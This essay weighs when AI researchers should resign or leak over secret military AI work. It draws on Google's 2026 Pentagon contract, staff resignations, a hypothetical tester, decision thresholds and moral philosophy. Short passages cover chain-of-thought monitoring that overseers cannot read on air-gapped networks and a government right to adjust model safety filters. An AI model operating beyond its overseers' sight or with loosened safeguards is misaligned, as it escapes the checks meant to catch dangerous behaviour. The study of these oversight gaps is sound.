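Several researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, faced a version of this choice in 2026. On 27 April, about 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), they wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses.

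Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The employee signers were about 0.3% of Google's workforce, which Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat* puts at nearly 195,000, but more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents.

The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, relaying Reuters and The Information, reports that the contract also requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings and filters at the government's request. Under one clause, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

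Lawyers doubted that the clause about surveillance and weapons in Google's Pentagon contract would stop anything. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says the phrase "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" needn't mean that a person is involved between choosing a target and firing at it. OpenAI says its own deal left it in full control of its safety systems.

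Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years of working on AI safety at DeepMind. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his months-long campaign before that. He organized a petition from about 250 colleagues to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Senior managers kept telling him that Google wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, and Google later signed one.

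Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned in early October. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and he has argued that current models are "not robust enough" for those settings.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holidays. Her last day was 20 October. She wrote in a letter to colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military.

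Others left as well. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported a director's departure in June. Turner names him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android phone security. According to EconoTimes, the BBC said more staff had left or were preparing to leave but gave no total.

Google told the BBC that it reviews government contracts against its AI principles and usage policies, and that it forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns. In April it said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It called the access it was giving the Pentagon "a responsible approach to supporting national security". These replies mostly concern what Google does before it signs a contract, while the researchers were complaining about what it can see and stop afterwards.

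The three didn't all need to be confident of the same thing. Liguori objects to helping a military kill people, and she could learn from the news that Google was selling to militaries. Her objection didn't depend on how likely the program was to be reckless. Kirsch's claim that the models aren't robust enough is about danger, and he was well placed to judge it. Turner mainly complains that Google abandoned its promises, although he also makes a technical argument about danger.

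Turner thinks DeepMind would have to rely heavily on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, to show that an advanced system was safe. On a military network cut off from the internet, Google's staff couldn't read that reasoning, and he thinks that by default no trained military engineer would be reading it either. He says he is guessing about the setup, but the guess is plausible because Google announced in 2025 that its air-gapped equipment, which has no outside connection, was authorized for secret Pentagon work. He doesn't know whether the Pentagon has trained its own monitors, just as Ruth doesn't know about the lock.

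They also resigned publicly. Turner's essay criticizes Dean, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and the computer scientist Stuart Russell by name. He acknowledges that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations and asks them to weigh those accounts accordingly. As far as anyone has reported, he revealed no classified information, but if he is mistaken, his essay could harm the reputations of the people he names, a risk that quiet refusal avoids.

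### Did refusing change anything?

Turner didn't expect ordinary resignations to work. He thought Google wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might care if ten people who were hard to replace did, or if Dean alone did. If he was right, 5 units would be too high for most people and far too low for a few.

Google's staff had more success in 2018. Thousands protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned over it (Fortune, 2018). Google then decided not to seek further work on the project. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that employees have much less leverage over the new contract.

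The earlier revolt still had an effect eight years later. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after protests. They also worried about a legal brief that Google researchers had signed in support of Anthropic. The Pentagon made the deal anyway, and other companies carried on with Maven, so it's hard to say that the revolt made anyone safer. Even so, a resignation can make a company a less reliable supplier without the person who left ever knowing.

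### Is not being able to check a reason to refuse?

The April letter's argument doesn't require evidence of misuse. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that the signers wanted Google to reject all classified work because harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Kirsch similarly told the BBC that Google seems to have no veto and "limited visibility". IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that Google's models select targets on their own.

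The lack of visibility is very weak evidence about the Pentagon. No military, however careful, would let a supplier watch its secret operations, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The refusal to accept binding limits is slightly stronger evidence, because a customer with no interest in a use has less reason to insist on keeping it available. But the Pentagon could also insist on "any lawful use" because it doesn't want companies deciding how it fights.

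The argument is stronger when applied to what happens after a researcher decides to stay. Someone working for an ordinary customer can wait, and leave if the customer does something terrible, but a researcher doing classified work may never hear the news that would make her leave.

Suppose the 20 units for avoiding complicity stand for ten years of contributing to a reckless program, or 2 units a year. If Ruth would discover the truth after one year and leave, refusing now spares her only one year's contribution. The benefit is 5 + 2 = 7 units, and the threshold is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. If she would never find out, refusing spares her all ten years and the threshold is 15%. A researcher who sees a 20% chance that the program is reckless could reasonably stay in the first case but should leave in the second, even though her evidence is the same.

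That is a good argument, but it still needs some evidence of danger. If Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance that the program is dangerous, she should stay even if she will never learn more.

The letter seems to make a stronger claim, that people shouldn't contribute to work they can't check, whatever the probability of harm. In the formula, this gives refusal value whether the program is reckless or sound. If avoiding unverifiable work is worth 4 units in both cases, it cancels the 4 units of harm and personal loss, and the threshold falls to zero.

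This argument applies to too many people, because nearly everyone contributes to things they can't inspect. An electrician who wires an army base can't check what happens inside it, and a company that publishes an open-weight model can't check how people use it. We usually rely on somebody else to inspect these things, so what matters is whether anyone trustworthy can see how the Pentagon uses the models and has the power to object.

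Turner accepts this in his proposal, which would have had a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, check compliance without exposing secret operations. It would also have given the company access to the legal opinions behind any planned use that the government called lawful. Although he signed the April letter, he writes that refusing all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line, though better than having no line. An inspector general or a congressional committee might provide some of the same assurance if it examined these systems and had staff who understood them.

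Turner also had a reason to doubt the assurances that nobody could check. Hassabis had told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed, but in February 2025 he had co-written the announcement that removed Google's ban on weapons and surveillance work. In a message to colleagues, Turner asked how he could rely on careful oversight he couldn't see if he couldn't trust a statement that was so easy to check. Hassabis says the basic principle was always that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. On that reading, the principle could stay the same even though the list of forbidden uses was removed. It's still reasonable for an employee to give the next assurance less weight.

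Turner rejects the defense that Google isn't knowingly supporting autonomous weapons, replying that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He is right if the company chose not to know, as Google did when it agreed to terms that keep it from finding out, though it could have walked away. But Ruth's compartment was there before she arrived, and she has been trying to find out what it hides, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she stops asking.

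### If the careful people leave

A program that loses its most cautious staff may become more dangerous. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results count, George should take the job. Williams thought judging only by results missed something important about a person's relation to his own actions.

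Ruth's replacement might test less thoroughly and never notice the second channel. Suppose her leaving would make a reckless program 5 units worse instead of 5 better. If avoiding complicity is worth 20 units, the threshold rises from 15% to 25%, so she should still leave at 45%. If her leaving would make things 16 units worse, the threshold is 80% and she should stay. If avoiding complicity has no value, she should never leave a job where she does more good than her replacement would.

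Hassabis has argued for staying. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he gave up negotiating formal safeguards with Google and tried to build trust instead, because someone "at the table" can help decide a safety issue when it comes up. Turner answers that Hassabis was at the table for this contract and got no binding limit. Turner adds that employees who stay after a company crosses their clearest line teach it that it can ignore them next time.

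Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and there is a little evidence that caution inside Google sometimes works. In February, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* says the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Insiders can also lose influence. After Google reshuffled its AI leadership in August, some DeepMind employees thought the unit had lost more of its independence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

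How much this objection matters depends on the job. Liguori had joined to make power grids more efficient, and it's hard to see how doing that for another year would have made a military network safer. The objection is serious for a safety researcher like Turner, and even more serious for Ruth, who works directly on the agent.

The objection is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep a good salary, and it gives no point at which to stop working on the program. Ruth can guard against this by deciding beforehand what her presence has to achieve. For example, if nobody has let her retest the agent by the week before deployment, she should stop telling herself that she is there to make it safe.

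When many worried people leave, a less obvious problem is that the remaining testers will be the ones who were least worried to begin with. If a manager then asks them whether anything is wrong, they will say that all is well, and the manager may take their agreement as good evidence of safety.

### Leaving the evidence behind

Ruth will lose access to the logs on the day she resigns, and her former colleagues can't legally tell her whether the problem was fixed. If she is 45% sure the program is dangerous when she leaves, she may still be 45% sure ten years later, which is bad for her and for anyone she might have warned.

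How much she would lose by leaving depends on how much more she could learn in the job. If a government laboratory has taken over the testing and nobody will answer her questions, she would learn very little by staying another year. If she is due to test a repaired version next month, she could learn a great deal. At the earlier figure of 2 units a year, a month's contribution to a reckless program would do about 0.17 units of harm, so waiting a month would do little harm.

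Better evidence might not help her decide whether to resign, though. Asking whether a safety review exists would move her estimate from 45% to about 21% if the answer is yes, and to about 85% otherwise. If her threshold for resigning is 67%, she should stay after a yes and resign otherwise, but if it is 15%, she should resign either way.

She should still ask, because the answer could affect whether she does anything beyond resigning. A report to an inspector general will also be more useful if she makes it before she gives notice. She can't take the logs with her, but while she works there she can tell an investigator which ones to open.

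## Should a higher personal cost require more confidence?

Ruth could lose her job for telling an investigator which logs to open, and she could go to prison for giving the same logs to a reporter. It seems natural that she should be more confident before taking the bigger risk. The threshold formula appears to support this, because it adds her own loss to the harm a leak does to other people. In the original example, her loss of 10 units raises the threshold for a leak from 21% to 29%.

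But a confidence threshold can mark when she is permitted to leak or when she is obliged to, and her own loss affects the two very differently.

### When she may leak and when she must

People are usually morally permitted to accept a loss themselves that it would be wrong to impose on someone else. In *Accommodating Options*, the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines someone who could take a holiday in Fiji but pays for another person to visit Belgium instead. Even if the recipient enjoys Belgium less than the giver would have enjoyed Fiji, the giver has done nothing wrong.

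Whether Ruth may leak therefore depends on what the leak does to others. With G at 100, H at 20 and S at 5, the threshold is:

(20 + 5) ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 21%

The confidence needed for leaking to be better for everyone else stays at 21%, whether Ruth would face an awkward week or death. If her confidence is between 21% and 29%, leaking has a worse expected result than silence, but only because of what happens to her. If she is willing to bear that, it's hard to see who else could object.

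Whether she *must* leak is a separate question. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, argued that morality should let people give their own interests more weight than other people's. He was responding partly to Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist and complained that a morality requiring the best results cuts people off from their own convictions. Scheffler stated the idea as a rule in an essay he added to the 1994 edition. People may count their own losses M times, and they have to do what is best overall only if every alternative would make others lose more than M times what they themselves would save by choosing it.

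If M is 3, Ruth must leak once the expected gain to others is at least three times her own loss:

(20 + 5 + 3 × 10) ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 46%

Ruth's credence is 45%, slightly too low for the duty to apply. She shouldn't put much weight on that result, because the argument gives no reason to count her loss exactly three times. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision of his own rule "wholly artificial". The duty would begin at 38% if she could count her loss only twice, and at 63% if she could count it five times.

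Some people may have given up part of this extra weight. Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise or voluntarily takes on a special obligation can't neglect it just because it is inconvenient. Some reasons that would excuse a passerby from entering a burning building don't excuse a firefighter. If the public paid Ruth to raise the alarm about dangerous software, she might have to count her loss only once, and her duty would begin at 29%. But she works for a supplier, and by filing her report she did what a tester is supposed to do.

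### A rule for uncertain choices

Putting the tripled loss straight into the formula and requiring Ruth to do whatever then comes out best would only move her single threshold from 29% to 46%. Leaking at 40% would then be wrong, even if she were happy to take the risk. Lazar (2017), in *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options*, argues more generally that a theory which lets people favor or sacrifice their own interests needs a new decision rule as well as new values to put into it.

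In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar proposes that an act is permissible if no alternative has a better expected result. It is also permissible if each better alternative either demands an unreasonable sacrifice from the person for the extra good it does, or is better only because it is better for that person. The first exception lets Ruth stay silent at 40% confidence. The second lets her leak at 25%, when silence is better only because it spares her. Scheffler's rule guarantees permission to leak only from 29%, where leaking becomes best overall. *Accommodating Options* notes that his theory didn't deal with sacrifices that fall short of the best result.

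Lazar uses runaway trolleys to argue that one scale of importance isn't enough. He thinks it is permissible to divert a trolley from ten people toward two. He also thinks that if one trolley threatens his son, another threatens ten strangers and he can stop only one, he may save his son. But he thinks he may not save his son by diverting a trolley onto two people. On a single scale, saving ten outranks sparing two and saving his son outranks saving ten, so saving his son would outrank sparing the two, which contradicts his third judgment. The three judgments are consistent only if a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being strong enough to require it, so that saving ten lives can justify killing two people without requiring a father to let his son die.

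His rule counts *expected* costs. Ruth's 10 units might be 2 for a job she is certain to lose plus 8 for a one-in-five chance of a prison sentence that she counts as 40. If prosecutors caught every leaker, her expected cost would be 42, and no level of confidence would oblige her to leak.

### Three researchers

Suppose Dan works on an unclassified part of a national AI program. If he talks to a reporter, he will break a confidentiality agreement and lose his job, a personal loss of 2 units. For Ruth, who risks prosecution, the loss is 10 units. For Lin, who works in a closed state and risks her life, it is 35. The benefits and harms to other people would be the same for all three leaks.

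| | Personal loss | Permissible from | Best overall from | Obligatory from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan (job) | 2 | 21% | 23% | 26% |
| Ruth (prosecution) | 10 | 21% | 29% | 46% |
| Lin (life) | 35 | 21% | 50% | Never |

If all three are 40% sure that their programs are reckless, Dan must leak, while Ruth and Lin may leak but don't have to. A higher personal cost doesn't change how confident someone must be before leaking is permissible, but it widens the range in which leaking is optional. That range covers about 5 percentage points for Dan and 25 for Ruth, and for Lin it covers everything from 21% up.

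In the table, only the leaker suffers. Lazar lets people sacrifice only their own interests, so parents may not sacrifice their children's. If Lin's government would also punish her parents, and this adds 30 units to S, she needs more confidence because of the danger to them and may not leak until she is 46% sure. The table also shows the same chance of success for Lin's leak as for Dan's, though censors might suppress hers. If that risk cut G to 50, her permissible threshold would be 36% even if her family were safe.

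A "never" in the last column holds only while the other figures stay the same. If G rose to 1,000, Lin would have a duty to risk her life at just 13% confidence. Many people will find that too demanding, and Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) drops the fixed proportion. For example, the weight might grow with the loss, so that Dan counts his job three times and Lin counts her life thirty times. She would then have no duty to leak even if G were 1,000, though a large enough G would still create one. States that draft soldiers evidently don't think there is an absolute limit on risking one's life, although a draft shares the risk among many people.

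Losses can also differ widely within one office. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, argues that the duty to report should shrink as the likely repercussions grow, and that these tend to be worse for people with less power at work. Kenyon says De George and Davis overlook this by imagining one standard whistleblower. This is a little unfair to De George, whose last condition mentions a reasonable cost, but neither he nor Davis says how the duty should vary. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on the job could lose much more than Dan by having the same conversation. It seems better to ask about such losses directly than to infer them from someone's social group, because a senior person can be vulnerable too.

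### The least Ruth can do

*Accommodating Options* also describes a burning building with ten people inside. A rescuer who uses the first door can save one of them without getting hurt. Using the second door would save that person and three more but leave the rescuer with some bruises. Using the third would save all ten but leave the rescuer with severe burns over the whole body. Lazar thinks the rescuer must accept the bruises to save four people instead of one, but needn't accept the burns to save all ten.

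Ruth could report to an inspector general instead of leaking or doing nothing. In the earlier example, a report would do almost no harm, and it would do 60 units of good if the program is reckless. If reporting costs her 5 units, she must do it once she is 25% sure. She is already 45% sure, so the danger of leaking doesn't justify doing nothing.

Leaking instead would add 40 units of good and 5 units of personal loss. It becomes permissible at 42% confidence, uncomfortably close to her 45%, and obligatory only at 67%. If a mistaken leak did 25 units of harm to others instead of 20, the threshold for permissibility would be 46%, and she would have to stop at the report.

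### Why should her own loss count extra?

Someone who thinks everyone's interests matter equally will reject a multiplier of three, or any other. On this impartial view, as Kagan (1984) describes it in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, morality can require any sacrifice, and people may never favor themselves at the expense of the greater good. He acknowledges that the view conflicts with ordinary intuitions, but complains that almost everyone accepts this objection uncritically.

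On the impartial view, the table's "best overall" column gives the only threshold, so a higher personal cost requires more confidence for permission as well as for duty. Lin may not leak until she is 50% sure, and at 51% she must. A common objection is that this view requires her to risk death at 51%. But it is just as odd to say that she would wrong somebody by taking the risk at 45%, when only the danger to Lin herself makes leaking worse overall than staying silent.

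Lazar offers two explanations of why people have more say over their own losses. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (2020), he argues that people own their interests and so are entitled to a say in whether those interests count for or against an act. This explains why Lin may either ignore her own loss or insist on it, but it doesn't obviously explain why there is any limit on how much she may insist. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, he argues that if people always had to do what was best overall, they would be "mere sites for the realisation of value". People matter in themselves, but because this is true of everyone, each person's interests must sometimes give other people duties.

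That is a decent reason for some extra weight, but it doesn't settle how much. The people Ruth's agent might kill could fairly ask why her career should count three times as much as theirs. Someone who finds that hard to answer should lower the confidence at which she has a duty to act from 46% toward 29%. At her 45% confidence, she would then have that duty, at least if silence is the only alternative.

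### Silence is easier to excuse than taking part

So far, the extra weight Ruth gives her own losses has excused her for failing to stop a harm. Using the same excuse for causing one seems much worse. Kagan raised this objection to Scheffler. Most people think they aren't required to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If that is because they are allowed to weigh their own loss many times more heavily than a stranger's, then it seems they are also allowed to kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

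Scheffler replied that the sacrifices aren't equal. A murderer risks prison, guilt and the loss of friends, so the inheritance is worth far less than $10,000 in the bank. Refraining from harm also usually requires little sacrifice. Feeding everyone who is starving abroad would require a great deal, but not mailing them poisoned food requires none. He also considered adding a flat prohibition on harming people for the sake of one's own projects.

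The argument that refraining requires little sacrifice doesn't work well for Ruth. If she keeps working on the agent, she contributes to whatever it does, and to stop contributing she has to resign and lose her salary. An insider who could count that loss at three times its value might keep building a reckless weapon for years. So a theory that gives her own losses extra weight also needs something like Scheffler's prohibition or Lazar's principle that duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to help.

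The refusal example included such a difference by counting 20 units for avoiding complicity. With those units, and her loss of 3 counted three times, Ruth must resign once she is 38% sure. A former tester who left before the trouble started has no contribution to end. If he could do the same 5 units of good for the same loss of 3, also counted three times, he would never have a duty to act, however sure he was. Including the 20 units and also refusing to let Ruth triple her loss would be double counting. The 20 units may be far too many for a tester like Ruth, but they fit an engineer who is extending the range of strikes the agent can plan.

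Someone can also do wrong under so much pressure that we hardly blame them. In 1884 two shipwrecked English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate a dying cabin boy. A court convicted them of murder, but they served only six months. If Lin keeps working on a reckless program because officials would otherwise kill her, her work may still be wrong, but few people could fairly condemn her.

### A sure loss for an uncertain good

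Ruth would certainly lose her job by leaking, but she would do good only if the program is reckless and somebody listens. It may seem unfair to demand a definite sacrifice from her for an uncertain benefit, even when the expected benefit is larger.

One way to include this is to count uncertain effects at half their value. If Ruth halves only G, her duty to leak begins at 79%. But the harm she might do to a sound program and the rival's use of her secrets are also uncertain. If she halves G, H and S and still counts her loss of 10 three times, her duty begins at 71%. The threshold for permissible leaking doesn't change, because halving all the effects on other people leaves them in the same proportion. Halving all three gives the same result as counting her own loss six times instead of three, so anyone who already gives their own loss extra weight should check that they aren't making the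 same allowance twice.

People also accept sure losses for uncertain benefits in other cases. A health officer can make someone stay at home for two weeks without pay when the chance that they are infectious is only 5%. Because the infection might spread to hundreds of people, few would say that the officer must be as certain of the infection as of the lost wages.

The objection is stronger when nobody can reasonably put a number on the benefit. Lazar describes a talented soldier who is nearly sure to save some friends by going to war but can't give a precise probability that the war is unjust. He says many people would give somewhat more weight to what the soldier knows precisely. Ruth knows what would happen to her career far better than she knows how a newspaper story would affect a foreign military. This gives her some reason to set the threshold for the duty above 46%, but it doesn't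 justify ignoring a large danger merely because she can't estimate its size precisely.

### How the cost affects what she believes

All these thresholds take Ruth's credence as given. But a person who stands to lose a lot by acting may also come to think the evidence is weaker, without noticing that the potential loss influenced their judgment.

In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested how people's interests affect their reading of evidence. Pairs of students read the same file about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to settle. When the students knew their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants',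 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

The students had the same documents and a reason to be accurate, so the experiment is good evidence that interests can affect how people take in facts. It also suggests that Ruth should write down how likely she thinks recklessness is before she looks up the sentence for leaking.

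People also check unwelcome results more thoroughly. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a paper strip that supposedly tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency but never changed color. Students who had been told that no change was bad news waited longer for one and were more likely to repeat the test than those who thought it was good news. Ruth might similarly want forty more runs after seeing three failures in forty, but accept a patch after only three clean runs.

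Others avoid finding out. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that the $6 option left a stranger with $1 and the $5 option gave the stranger $5, 74% took the fairer split. In another version, participants didn't know which choice was better for the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked, and when the $6 option again left the stranger with $1, 38% chose the fairer split. The groups were small, but a 2023 meta-analysis led by Linh Vu found a similar pattern across many such experiments, with about 40% of people choosing not to know.

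These were students playing for a few dollars or less, and nobody has tested the effect on people who work with classified software and risk prison. The effect on Ruth could be larger because she has more to lose, or smaller because she would think for much longer. Asking whether a safety review exists is still uncomfortably similar to pressing the button. She might have good reasons for not asking, but she should be suspicious of them if she keeps finding new ones.

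Fear can make Ruth count her loss twice. Suppose an unbiased reading of her evidence would make her 50% confident that the program is dangerous, above the 46% at which she must leak if silence is the only alternative. If worry about prison lowers her confidence to 35%, she will conclude that leaking is optional. But the 46% threshold already gives her loss from prison triple weight, so she shouldn't also let that worry make her trust the logs less.

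The bias can reverse after someone has made a sacrifice. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter before they could join a discussion group, which turned out to be very boring. These women rated the group more highly than those who had an easier test or none. If the same thing happens to people who resign in protest, Ruth may become surer that the program is reckless after she quits, without learning anything new about it.

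### Does evidence or fear decide who reports?

Surveys suggest that fear affects who speaks up less than people expect, even if it distorts belief this much. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, asked a large sample of them what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing. They gave more weight to saving lives, and to whether the agency would act on their report, than to punishment or reward.

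But people may say they would report wrongdoing in a hypothetical case and then not do so in a real one. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling nearly 19,000 people and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing predicted intention to report better than they predicted actual reporting. Studies of intentions may therefore exaggerate how much any single factor matters, including strong evidence. In the Hamburg experiment, where people acted for real money, employees reported far more often when they couldn't lose their jobs for it.

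It's also hard to separate weak evidence from fear as reasons for keeping quiet. Fear can make people less sure, so someone who was afraid may sincerely say they kept quiet because they were unsure. A survey would then record weak evidence as the reason. Strong evidence and low personal risk probably both encourage people to report, but the research doesn't show convincingly which matters more in a secret program.

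### What a sacrifice shows

People often take a whistleblower more seriously when she has given up a great deal. There is some reason for this, because liars and attention seekers have less to gain from a disclosure that leads to prison. Boot (2019) argues in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* that leaking should remain a crime, partly because the risk discourages frivolous and deliberately false disclosures.

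Suppose 100 people claim that their programs are reckless. Fifty are lying, and their programs are not reckless. The other 50 believe what they say, and 20 of them are right. An outsider who knows only this should give each claim a 20% chance of being true. If the threat of prison deters all the liars and none of the honest people, 20 of the remaining 50 claims are true. The outsider's confidence in each should then rise to 40%, but most of the people who still come forward are mistaken. A longer prison sentence would raise that figure only if it deterred a larger share of the mistaken people than of those who are right.

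A personal penalty might filter out some false claims, since people with better evidence are often surer and so more willing to accept it. Suppose that 20 of 50 honest people are right about the danger. If 60% of those who are right would still come forward, and 30% of those who are wrong, then 12 of 21 claims would be true, or 57%. But people can also be confident because they don't know what another compartment of the program contains. And a harsh enough penalty silences careful people who are 50% sure, leaving both those who are certain for good reasons and those who are certain for bad ones. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. Their sacrifice showed that they were sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

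Boot proposes a defense that requires a sincere and reasonable belief, but not a pure motive. He points out that disclosing the Watergate scandal served the public even if resentment over a missed promotion played a part. But he wouldn't protect someone who leaks documents to impress friends and happens to expose a real wrong. A willingness to go to prison helps show sincerity, but only the evidence can show that the belief is reasonable.

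Silence is likewise weaker evidence of safety when speaking is dangerous. An outsider might think there is a 20% chance that a program is reckless and know that one insider would have seen the signs. If that insider is like Dan and would speak up about a reckless program half the time, his silence should lower the outsider's estimate to about 11%, assuming nobody leaks from a sound program. If the insider is like Lin and would speak up only 2% of the time, her silence should leave the estimate at almost 20%.

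## What can colleagues and outside advisers add before anyone acts?

Most secret programs have more than one insider who could speak up. This affects how much anyone can infer from their silence and how sure each of them should be before leaking. If any of 20 people can leak alone, the most alarmed person makes the decision, and that person is more likely than any of the other 19 to have overestimated the danger.

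### The most alarmed person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each member of a group can do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a secret, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Some will judge it too favorably and others too harshly. If it would do more harm than good, one member who judges it too favorably is enough to make it happen, even if nobody is selfish and the group's judgments are right on average.

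Auctions have a similar problem. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

Suppose each of 20 colleagues has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a sound program is reckless and leaking. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

For a group of 20 people to have only a 5% chance of raising any false alarm, each person's chance would have to be about 0.26% if their mistakes are independent. If all 20 instead rely on the same misleading log, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the group's chance may be little more than 5% even if each person's chance is 5%.

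Bostrom and his coauthors cite Joseph Rotblat's conduct years before he left Los Alamos as a possible example. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. By their account, this started the British bomb project, though historians usually give more credit to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Physicists elsewhere were making the same discovery, so Rotblat's silence would have kept the secret only if all of them had stayed silent too.

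### How a group can correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so, enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They suggest three ways to apply it.

The simplest way colleagues and advisers can help is to share their evidence and reasons. Compartmentalization prevents much of this, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the act in dispute. Ruth can compare results with other testers who have access to the logs, but if there is a lock, she can't compare them with whoever built it.

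People can also adjust their beliefs by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favor of acting. Say Ruth and three other testers have each run their own tests, and any tester would be alarmed 50% of the time by a reckless program and 5% of the time by a sound one. If Ruth starts out 20% confident that the program is reckless, her own alarm should raise that to 71%. Learning that the other three aren't alarmed should lower it to 27%. Even if she can't ask them, she can work out that a leak based on her alarm alone would be a mistake if none of them were alarmed.

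The remaining method is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Ruth could follow the law, a majority vote, or her best guess at how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although that person could still make mistakes. In 1974, American biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the risks together, and in February 1975 they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California.

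Following the law on state secrets means not leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle can mean deferring to a biased institution. They also note that a vote can be skewed if it leaves out people who gave up the ability to act because of what they believed. A vote among testers, for example, would be skewed if the most worried had already resigned.

### Are insiders already too quiet?

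This principle would have prevented some leaks that many people are glad of. Most people with access to the Vietnam War history that Daniel Ellsberg leaked presumably didn't think he should publish it, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the example of Ellsberg's leak themselves and say it isn't clear that following their principle throughout history would have made things better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that history doesn't support them. That goes a bit too far, because Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also reply that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public. But a leaker can easily imagine the public on her side, so such a vote wouldn't restrain anyone much.

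Their most important qualification is that the principle could make matters worse if something else already discourages people from acting alone, as the threat of prison does in a secret program. Fear can prevent as many false alarms as a higher standard of evidence, but the two have very different effects on true alarms.

Suppose each of 20 people would recognize a reckless program half the time and mistake a sound one for reckless 5% of the time. By requiring stronger evidence, each could reduce their false alarm rate to 0.26%. If the evidence varies along a bell curve, each would then recognize a reckless program only about 12% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 20 would raise the alarm about it would still be over 90%.

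If fear kept 19 out of every 20 alarmed people silent, false alarms would also fall to about that level. But fear would silence people who were right just as often, so the chance that anybody spoke up about a reckless program would be only about 40%. Asking frightened people to be even more reluctant would lower that chance further and prevent few additional false alarms.

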